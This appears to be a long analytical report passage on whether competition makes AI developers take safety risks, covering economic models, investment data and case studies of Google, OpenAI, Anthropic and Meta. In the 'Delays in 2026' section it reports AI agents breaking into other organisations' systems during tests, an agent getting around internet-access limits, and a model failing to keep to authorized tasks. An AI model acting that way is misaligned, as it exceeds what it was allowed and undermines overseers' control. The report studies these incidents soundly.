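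But there are reasons to take the fear of falling behind seriously. DeepSeek has said that its goal is AGI, so China's official plans may not be a good guide to what Chinese companies are trying to do. The Chinese government could also change its mind without announcing it. Espionage could easily erase a lead of a few months. Such a lead might also matter a great deal if AI systems began to improve themselves, because whoever was ahead at that point might pull away very quickly.

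Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the United States should protect its lead because a country well ahead can give up some of that lead to make AI safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since a leader who knows it is far ahead chooses more safety. But the country must also be willing to give up some of its lead, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would do so. It also warns that China might attack before the United States could secure its advantage.

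There is fairly good evidence that American models have been ahead. The evidence that China isn't racing to superintelligence is weaker, because it depends on what the Chinese government does and says in public. A rival may build less than it can, as the Soviet Union did during the supposed missile gap, or build faster than expected, as it did with the atomic bomb.

The belief can also become self-fulfilling. If American leaders act as if China is racing, Chinese leaders may conclude that they must race too, which is the security dilemma Jervis described. Something similar may have happened with missiles. The Soviet Union began a large ICBM program in the 1960s, after the United States had built up its force to close a gap that didn't exist.

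## Investing and adopting because rivals do

The United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear missiles partly because the other did, and this probably made neither of them safer. Companies and families can get into a similar position with a new technology if each adopts it mainly because others have.

### How one actor's progress sets others back

A worker might take a more dangerous job because it pays more, and spend the extra money on a house near a better school. If other workers do the same, house prices rise, no more children get into the good schools than before, and all the workers are in more danger. No worker has a reason to consider the harm to the others. The economist Robert Frank has used examples like this since the 1980s to explain positional externalities.

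Economists also call such contests rat races. In a 1976 model by George Akerlof, employers can't tell how able their workers are, but they can see the speed of the assembly line each worker chooses. Able workers choose a faster line than they would like, so that employers don't mistake them for less able ones. They do this for the pay, so a rat race doesn't require a positional preference.

Two rival companies can both adopt a technology that leaves them worse off without either copying the other. Suppose a company can pay 3 to adopt a technology that shifts 5 of profit to it from its only rival. It gains 2 by adopting, whether or not the rival does. Both companies therefore adopt, and each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had.

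Companies copy each other when the harm falls mainly on those that haven't adopted. Suppose a company that adopts alone spends 3 and gains only 2 in profit, while its rival loses 5 because it has to cut prices to keep its customers. Neither company wants to adopt alone. But a company that expects its rival to adopt does better to adopt too, because it then loses 3 instead of 5. This is a stag hunt, so fear of being left behind can start a race that neither company wants.

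### Why investors copy one another's bets

A similar fear can lead investors to put too much money into a risky technology, as DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) show in *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*. The investors in their model are rational and dislike risk. They care about their relative wealth only because they will later compete with one another for things that money can buy. In an article from Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2007) gives the example of housing, which costs more where the neighbors are rich. Someone who misses a boom may no longer be able to afford a house there, even though they have lost no money.

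In a simplified example, everyone in a town has 100 and can put 20 of it into a new technology, which has a one-in-eight chance of paying 140 and otherwise pays nothing. The investment loses 2.5 on average. The table shows the possible results for one person if all the neighbors invest.

| | Technology succeeds | Technology fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after investing | 220 | 80 |
| Wealth after staying out | 100 | 100 |
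| Wealth relative to neighbors after investing | 100% | 100% |
| Wealth relative to neighbors after staying out | 45% | 125% |

If all the neighbors invest, staying out keeps a person's absolute wealth safe but makes their relative wealth risky. They would still average 115 percent of the neighbors' wealth by staying out, so only someone who strongly dislikes the risk of falling far behind would invest. For example, someone who values relative wealth r at −1/r² would invest if all the neighbors did, because investing is then worth −1 to them and staying out is worth −1.17 on average. They would not invest if none of the neighbors did.

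DeMarzo and colleagues find that people may keep investing even when the expected return is negative, and that they overinvest more when the technology is riskier. DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer's *Diversification as a public good* adds that such herding can leave investors worse off than they could have been. Rigoglioso gives the example of telecommunications companies that laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. By 2003 their networks had lost more than 90 percent of their peak value. But the companies may simply have overestimated demand, so the example doesn't test the theory.

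This kind of copying protects a position that a racer already has, whereas tournaments encourage laggards to gamble. A racer that is level with its rivals has at least as much reason to copy them as one that is behind, so the copying gives little support to premise 3, that being behind makes risky options more attractive.

Investors might also copy one another because they learn from each other's decisions. In the model in *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023), nobody knows how good a new technology is, but each investor knows something about it, so one investor's decision is evidence for the others. An investor who copies for this reason should stop if they find out that the technology is poor, but one who is afraid of being left behind might continue.

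### Parents who pay more when other teenagers use AI

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) used four preregistered experiments with parents of teenagers to try to separate fear of falling behind from learning. The experiments appear in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

The two main experiments had 993 and 999 participants. The parents stated the most they would pay for their teenager to have a three-month premium subscription to an AI model, worth $60. They answered separately for cases in which 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI. One in 100 participants would receive either the subscription or a random sum of money, depending on their answer, so giving honest answers was in their interest.

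In the first experiment, parents would pay about $17 on average if 20 percent of other teenagers used AI, and about $28 if 80 percent did. The second experiment found a similar increase. But every parent gave an answer for each of four percentages, so some may have raised their answers because they thought they were expected to. The researchers told parents a real figure for teenagers' AI use only in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask how much they would pay.

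The researchers also tested whether parents would pay less after learning about a possible long-term harm. Everyone in the first experiment read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. About half also read that high school students who had used AI later scored nearly 20 percent lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on students' skills, but they would pay only 36 cents less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

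In the paper's second experiment, where nobody read about the benefits, parents who read about the harm would pay $4.22 less, a drop of about 19 percent. This suggests that information about the harm does reduce demand, although the paper's abstract says it doesn't. The estimates also imply that the information lowered parents' offers by about $2 when 20 percent of other teenagers used AI and by about $6 when 80 percent did. If fear of falling behind makes parents disregard the harm, the effect should be smaller when more teenagers use AI, not larger.

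In the first experiment, 57 percent of parents who had read about the harm preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents. Many who preferred a ban let their own teenager use AI. Thomas Schelling described a similar attitude among ice hockey players in the 1970s, who wouldn't wear helmets individually but would have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

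The researchers asked the 458 parents who held this apparently contradictory position to explain it. The most common type of answer, given by about 20 percent, was about keeping up with others. But this category was broad and included parents who thought teenagers should know how to use such a common tool. Other parents said that they allowed only limited use or couldn't control what their teenager did.

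The third and fourth experiments, with 200 and 674 parents, tested whether parents take other teenagers' use of AI as evidence that it is good. If they do, they should support a ban less when more teenagers use AI. Support was nearly the same whether parents imagined that 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI, and whether they read that 40 or 80 percent actually did. But wider use could also make a ban more attractive by intensifying the competition, and the two effects could cancel out.

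Parents' ratings of the AI product are better evidence. Those who read that 80 percent of teenagers used AI rated it only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who read 40 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. Parents would therefore probably not pay more mainly because wider use convinces them that the product is better. The remaining explanation is competition, but parents might care about rank itself or about the university places that depend on it, and the experiments don't distinguish between these motives.

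### What executives say about spending too little

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that companies may build too many data centers for the same reason. They have no data on this, but some executives describe spending too little as the greater danger.

On a call in July 2024, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, whether the industry might soon have more AI capacity than it needed. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, 2024). He said that data centers and servers last a long time and that Google could use them for other things, while failing to invest enough "to be at the front" would have much worse consequences. On the same call, the finance chief, Ruth Porat, warned that businesses and governments that didn't focus on technological progress would be left behind.

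Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar comparison in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he considered missing out on AI a far greater risk than losing money in a bubble. According to The Hans India's *Mark Zuckerberg Bets $600 Billion on AI Future*, he said it would be "very unfortunate" to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that Meta's risk was probably "in not being aggressive enough". In August 2026 he defended the spending differently, arguing in an essay for giving everyone access to superintelligence (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, 2026).

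These are public statements by people who want investors to accept enormous costs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the total capital spending, including non-AI spending, that the four biggest spenders planned for 2026.

| Company | Plan in January (billions) | Plan in October (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 | $220 |
| Google | $175–185 | $195–205 |
| Meta | $115–135 | $135–145 |
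| Microsoft | $140 or more (estimate) | $170 |
| Total | $640 or more | $720–740 |

In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In July, Microsoft still planned to spend $175 billion, but it later cut that amount because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

All four plans grew by roughly 10 to 20 percent during the year. The companies may have been copying one another, but they may also have seen the same increase in demand.

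### Fear or high expected returns?

An executive with no rivals could honestly say what Pichai said. Suppose a company loses $1 on each unit of capacity it builds but doesn't need, and misses out on $9 of profit for each unit it needs but doesn't have. To earn the most on average, it should build enough to meet demand in 90 percent of cases. It will then usually have too much capacity, so empty data centers wouldn't prove that fear caused the spending.

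There is also good evidence of demand. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82 percent in a year. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew 48 percent in the third quarter, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Amazon's cloud business grew 39 percent, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

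But the costs are growing quickly too. Citing the Financial Times, Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, and were $45.2 billion short a year later. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they announced their results. These figures show that investors were worried, but not why the companies spent the money, since a company that expects high returns in five years can also run short of cash now.

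*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simple condition for AI spending to pay for itself:

annual AI revenue ≥ capital spending / L + operating costs + rK

where L is how many years the equipment lasts, K is the capital invested and r is the annual cost of that capital. If the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 were all for AI, and r were 10 percent, they would need about $219 billion a year in revenue from it if the equipment lasted five years and $316 billion if it lasted three. They would also have to cover power, staff and other operating costs.

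A company that fails this test may still have acted rationally. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* describes some cloud spending as defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose customers. Suppose a cloud company earns 100 a year but would earn only 60 if its rivals invested and it didn't. Investing would cost 30 a year and bring in no new revenue, but the company would keep its existing customers. It is right to invest, because it would be left with 70 instead of 60. All the companies would be better off, though, if none of them invested.

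A company like this fears falling behind only because of what it would cost. High returns and fear can therefore both explain the same investment, since the return can be high precisely because staying out would be so expensive.

Companies can harm one another even when none of them is acting out of fear of falling behind. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies save money by replacing workers with AI, but the workers then have less to spend, which reduces every company's sales. Each company harms the others without trying to keep up with anyone. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) attributes heavy spending to the prize companies are competing for rather than to fear. In its model, companies trying to stay ahead of the competition often invest as much as they can afford, and most of them lose money.

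To tell these explanations apart, researchers could study how a company responds when a rival suffers a setback unrelated to demand. Suppose local officials refuse to let the rival build a data center. A company that invests because demand is high should build at least as much as before, since some of the rival's customers will need another supplier. A company that fears falling behind can build less without losing ground to that rival. A company that learns from its rival's decisions has no reason to change its plans, because the refusal is not evidence about demand.

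Companies' internal forecasts would help to distinguish defensive investment from investment motivated by rank. A board might approve AI projects with lower expected returns than it requires from other projects. If the forecasts already included the customers the company would lose by waiting and the profits it might later earn from leading, something other than profit probably influenced the decision.

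Until someone has data like this, demand seems enough to explain much of the spending by the three cloud companies. Meta's spending is harder to explain this way, because it makes most of its money from advertising. Its revenue grew 26 percent in the year to the third quarter, while its capital spending nearly doubled (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Zuckerberg's remarks also come closest to expressing fear of missing out. But Meta may simply be making a long-term bet that AI will improve its advertising or lead to new products.

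Large technology companies don't always have to match their rivals' spending. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that Apple, unlike its peers, had not greatly increased its AI spending relative to its revenue. Apple rents out far less computing power than those peers do, so it had fewer customers to lose.

Fear could also drive the demand itself. A company that sold AI subscriptions to the parents in the experiments would see strong sales and could expect good returns, even if it feared no rival. Cloud companies also sell a lot of computing power to AI developers racing one another. If those developers slowed down together, some of the demand that now justifies the data centers would disappear.

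### Losing money is different from cutting safety

If fear does make companies overspend, their shareholders and lenders lose most directly. Premise 4 concerns a different risk, that companies catch up by being less careful. A company can double its spending on chips and still run every safety test. The extra chips might even help safety research, which Gan suggests has to compete with other work for them.

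Heavy spending could still affect safety indirectly by making delays more expensive. If Meta's planned $140 billion of equipment lasts five years and its capital costs 10 percent a year, owning that equipment costs about $42 billion a year, or almost $5 billion for every six weeks. Meta could use most of it for other work during a six-week safety test, but if a tenth sat idle, that would add nearly $500 million to the cost of the test. Managers would then have a financial reason to skip the test even if they were no longer worried about a rival.

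## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

AI companies have faced decisions much like the one in the running example, where managers choose between a safety test and an earlier release. They have sometimes cut safety work or made it depend on what rivals do, and at other times delayed models that could have earned a lot of money. Few of these companies were clearly behind when they decided, so many of the cases provide little evidence about premise 3, that being behind makes risky options more attractive.

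### Google after ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT is probably the best evidence for the claim, because the company became less cautious soon after a rival overtook it. Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, but had let the public try only a limited version. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google was still acting like a cautious market leader two weeks later, when, according to CNBC, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

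In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March. In April, Davey Alba and Julia Love reported in Bloomberg that an employee who tried Bard thought its advice on scuba diving was likely to cause serious injury or death. They also reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added further risks to the assessment and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited launch.

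Besides changing Google's position, ChatGPT had shown that people wanted chatbots and would forgive their mistakes. Even a company with no fear of rivals might therefore have decided that a launch was less risky than it had thought.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was ahead in chatbots, but its managers wanted to hurry too. In April 2023 the New York Times quoted an email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, argued against worrying about problems that the company could fix later. He expected the company that introduced a product first to win in the long term just because it had started first. That belief gives a company reason to hurry whether it is ahead or behind. The comparison is rough, though, because Microsoft was far behind Google in search and may have felt like a laggard as well.

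Google earned most of its revenue from search advertising, which chatbots threatened. Its managers could have rushed to launch Bard, its chatbot, because they hated the thought of losing that business or because they had calculated what it was worth. The risk fell mostly on the company and its shareholders. A mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement for Bard helped reduce the market value of Google's parent company by about $100 billion in a day. Google is still a leading AI developer, so coming second in early 2023 didn't ruin the company, although the hurried launch may have helped it recover.

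### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, when OpenAI had a lead to protect, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that the company had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. They had six months to test GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Criddle's sources blamed competition for the shorter tests, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

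When OpenAI tested GPT-4, no other company had released a comparable model. In 2025, Google and DeepSeek were close behind. If competition did shorten OpenAI's tests, that would fit a leader who fears that rivals will catch up. It would also resemble the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is less careful when the second-place competitor is close.

The number of days spent testing a model is a poor measure of safety. A company that has already tested several similar models may not need to repeat every test, and automated tests can cover more in less time. The number of dangerous abilities that testers missed and users later discovered would be more informative.

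### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards it requires for dangerous models. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had included a similar clause in its policy in 2024.

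A company could justify such a clause without any of the four motives. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 5 in lost sales and prevents harm worth 20 by stopping criminals from using its model. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, most of the criminals will use that one, and the safeguard may prevent harm worth only 3. A company that cared about the public as much as about its own revenue could then reasonably drop the safeguard.

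This reasoning works for misuse but much less well for loss of control, because a careless rival doesn't reduce the danger that a company's own model might escape or attack someone. The clause could also weaken safeguards across the industry if companies disagreed about what counts as comparable, because each might relax its rules in response to the others.

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

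The new policy comes close to making premise 3 a rule, because Anthropic would stop for a danger if it were far ahead but might accept the same danger if it were level or behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader also takes less risk when its lead is larger.

Anthropic's stated reason is the fourth motive, fear of harm from a rival's victory, specifically the victory of a careless rival. But a company that wanted only profit would also welcome this policy. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned about three months before publishing the letter, counts the change among several safety policies that he thinks Anthropic compromised because of competition. He also says that Anthropic planned to stop letting customers choose to have none of their data stored, then reversed the decision. Keeping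 data makes misuse easier to detect, but some business customers don't want their supplier to keep it. The reversal looks like an attempt to compete for customers, and there is no sign that Anthropic was behind its rivals.

Anthropic's remaining promise to pause applies only if it has a significant lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a significant lead means more than that, Anthropic will almost never have to pause.

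### Delays in 2026

Anthropic and its rivals held back several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests. By early September, both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Fortune (2026).

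Later that month, one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model hadn't reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI said in November it had needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards.

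Meta is the most interesting case for premise 3, because it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If this is true, a company that was behind chose the slower and safer option. But Zuckerberg had a reason to present Meta as careful, because he was suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

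Anthropic's clearest act of restraint followed in the autumn, when it postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay was to last at least six weeks, the length of the safety test in the running example. Amodei said Anthropic needed the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief could copy to steal it) and to improve its alignment (how closely it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

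Anthropic postponed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the next American company was three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. The article reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that make models more capable or run them, and was moving over 100 more. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve the next generation.

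These delays have different costs:

| Type of delay | Effect on sales | Effect on the company's research lead |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a finished model off the market but use it internally | Immediate loss | Little or none |
| Wait before using a new model to improve the next one | None at first | Up to the length of the wait |
| Pause or postpone training | Loss when later models arrive late | Up to the length of the pause |

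A company that withholds a model can use it internally to write code and run experiments, and perhaps pull further ahead. Withholding a model is therefore compatible with a fear of falling behind. OpenAI could have lost customers by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision is weaker evidence than the training pauses against the claim that fear of falling behind leads developers to take risks.

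### Why did they hold back?

OpenAI's restraint is easiest to explain by its incidents. It had faced strong competition for years, but it paused shortly after its agents did something alarming. An incident can change a decision without making anyone less afraid of a rival. If a company with an enmity of 0.3 is choosing between winning and letting a rival succeed safely, it goes ahead when it thinks the risk of disaster is 20 percent, but holds back if an incident convinces it that the risk is 40 percent. The pauses show that companies can hold back despite competition, but a less competitive OpenAI might have paused earlier or for longer.

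Incidents also make companies bear more of the danger themselves. When a company's agents break into someone else's systems, the company may face lawsuits and investigations and lose customers. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that people who are optimistic about safety cite civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to be careful.

Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion accepts a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion. Liability may therefore explain why companies react strongly to break-ins and less strongly to a possible catastrophe.

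Rivals' troubles may also have made it easier to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with incidents in August, so neither had to fear that the other would continue at full speed. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. A rival that has already stopped provides some of that assurance.

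This doesn't explain Anthropic's delay in November nearly as well. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, Anthropic postponed its training while a strong competitor was moving quickly. Anthropic had not reported an incident as the cause. The delay is probably the best evidence against a strong version of the claim, in which no company will give up ground alone.

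Amodei may have expected regulation to reduce what Anthropic would lose by delaying its training. He wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A company that expects such a law gives up less by waiting before it has to, and its example may help persuade legislators. But no such law existed when Anthropic delayed its training, and the company couldn't know that one would pass.

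Investors could have pushed against a delay. Martin notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and that AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown in September. However, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the day its delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that a six-week delay didn't worry them much.

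### What outsiders can't see

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check that the delay took place. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for the original date and the new one, and decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The post still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also mentioned a delay in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

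The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress compared with its competitors. Amodei's essay, published after the shares began trading, presented the delay as an example of responsible behavior. Both descriptions could be accurate, and each suited its audience.

Companies have similar reasons to choose which decisions the public hears about. They announce delays that make them look careful, but the public usually learns about a shortened test only through a leak. Hardly anyone reports a test that ran as long as planned. A list of well-known cases therefore can't show how often competition affects safety.

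Anthropic's record can be used to argue both that it is racing and that it is holding back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin listed Anthropic's enormous deals for computing power, its heavy spending on faster AI research and its weaker Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei listed acts of restraint that involved sacrifice, such as strict filters against biological misuse and delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos from February to June. He has said the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions involved sacrifice, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in some cases.

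For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees, who can see more than outsiders, no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some want to keep such models inside the company, and others want to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

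These are fears about what executives will do, so they aren't evidence that executives have already released a model they knew to be unsafe. The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company. Keeping powerful models in-house isn't a complete safeguard, since the July break-in also involved models that OpenAI hadn't released.

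Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Because he was criticizing the company, his statement that he hadn't yet seen this happen is more convincing than it would be from an Anthropic executive. But he was there for only four months and may not have seen the most important decisions.

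Even a complete record of what companies did would not show what they would have done without rivals. Perhaps OpenAI would have automated and shortened its tests anyway. Researchers could get a little closer to an answer by recording how many days outside testers had with each new model and how the developer stood against its rivals at the time. If the same company gave testers less time when it was behind than when it was ahead, for models of similar capability, that would support premise 3. But there would be only a few dozen releases to compare, and companies might test later models faster because they had learned how.

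### The case for staying in front

Some people at AI companies think a careful developer has a moral reason not to fall behind. This is an altruistic form of the fourth motive. They fear that a careless rival would harm everyone, and they think their own company can prevent it.

Anthropic has made a version of this argument for years. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety first. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes their belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as studying them in theory. A safety technique that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, so researchers need the larger model to test it.

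Amodei also argues that a company can influence its competitors. In his strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", careful practices help a company attract staff and customers, and its competitors copy those practices to keep up. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join. After a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

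He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still have some influence on others without leading. This makes the case for being first weaker than implied by the remark Calvin attributes to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place".

Critics argue that Anthropic has sped up the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy leads others to copy its race for capability along with its safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks those practices are far from good enough. Zarkesh says Anthropic has pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, and has helped Chinese companies, which train their models on the output of Anthropic's.

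Whether a careful company does more good than harm depends on how much safer it is than its rivals and how much it speeds them up. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent if a less careful rival leads and 12 percent if the careful company does. Suppose also that the careful company's competing makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, and that each year of lost safety research adds 10 percentage points to the risk. The company then reduces the risk only if it makes dangerous AI arrive less than about 10 months sooner. If the rival is more careful than the company thinks, and the risk with the rival leading is really 15 percent, that limit falls to less than four months.

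A company that underestimates its rivals can do harm while sincerely trying to prevent it. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a reason to make this mistake, because the better it thinks of its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own speed as a safety measure. People who have built their identity around doing good may also find it painful to consider that their work is harmful. Zarkesh says this was true of him, and that he didn't recognize how much it had affected his thinking until he left.

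If he is right, fear of a rival's victory can sustain itself, because the fear justifies racing, and people who are racing have a reason to keep believing the worst about the rival. Coxon similarly told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Zarkesh also writes that he was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

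But distrust can be justified even when it is convenient. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and left partly because they thought it took safety too lightly, so they had some evidence for their distrust. It is unclear how much of the race Anthropic caused. Google was already rushing because of ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, before Anthropic had released a public chatbot. Zarkesh himself gives the company a lot of credit for delaying its training and moving researchers to safety work.

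Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would require slowing down for many years. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. If both are right, a careful American company could use its country's entire lead to work on safety and still not have enough time. It would need its rivals to slow down too, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust makes that harder to arrange.

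Zarkesh gives the recent example of OpenAI, which in November 2026 published figures that AI companies usually keep secret, showing how well its models predict text during training, and proposed using such figures to agree on limits. He sees this as an act of good faith, though he admits that OpenAI may favor limits that suit its own competitive position. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh criticized Amodei for giving the disclosure only one sentence in his essay. The brevity is weak evidence of bias, because an executive who judged OpenAI fairly might also wait to see whether it kept to such limits before praising it.

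## Which measures answer which motive

Rivals who distrust each other might still slow down together if something removed their reasons for speeding up. A board or a government could change a target, hide a ranking, share the prize or make the rival's victory harmless, as in the thought experiment about the skipped test. But a measure won't slow the race if it removes a reason that none of the rivals had.

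### Sharing the prize and paying for the danger

If companies race for the prize, a windfall clause should slow them down, but they may have to share a lot of the prize. In the earlier example from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each of two players 100. A player who expects its rival to deploy anyway will go first whenever a safe AI is worth more than 20. With the cost of a catastrophe to both players included, deployment is worthwhile only if a safe AI is worth more than 220.

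If the winner gives the other player a share S of the value, players start to race at a value of

I / (π(1 − 2S))

where I is the cost of deployment and π is the probability that the AI is safe. A share of 25 percent raises this value only from 20 to 40, and a share of 40 percent raises it to 100. To reach 220, the loser has to get about 45 percent. The money also has to go to the rival. If the winner gave half to the public and nothing to the rival, players would still race at any value above 40.

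Tan also considers a penalty for a player who deploys an unsafe AI. In this example it has to be 200, twice what a catastrophe costs each player. Because a shared loss deters neither player, the penalty has to equal both players' losses combined. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability is more useful for disasters that people survive. Smaller penalties still help, and one of 50 would raise the value at which players race from 20 to 70.

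Nobody could collect a penalty after the worst catastrophes, so Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This is stricter than the penalty in his formula, which a developer pays only if its AI is unsafe. Because the loss would be certain, the deposit could be smaller than the penalty. If an AI had a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, losing a deposit of 100 would deter its developer as much as a penalty of 200. The scheme would depend on how reliable the certificates were.

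Neither splitting the prize nor liability works well on players who fear what a rival would do. Suppose two players agree to split the value V equally, but one thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. Going first is worth 0.25V − 60 to that player and coming second is worth 0.2V − 60, so it goes first however small the prize. Under liability, a penalty of 200 normally stops a player from deploying when V is 60, but not if the player would lose more than 160 from its rival's safe victory.

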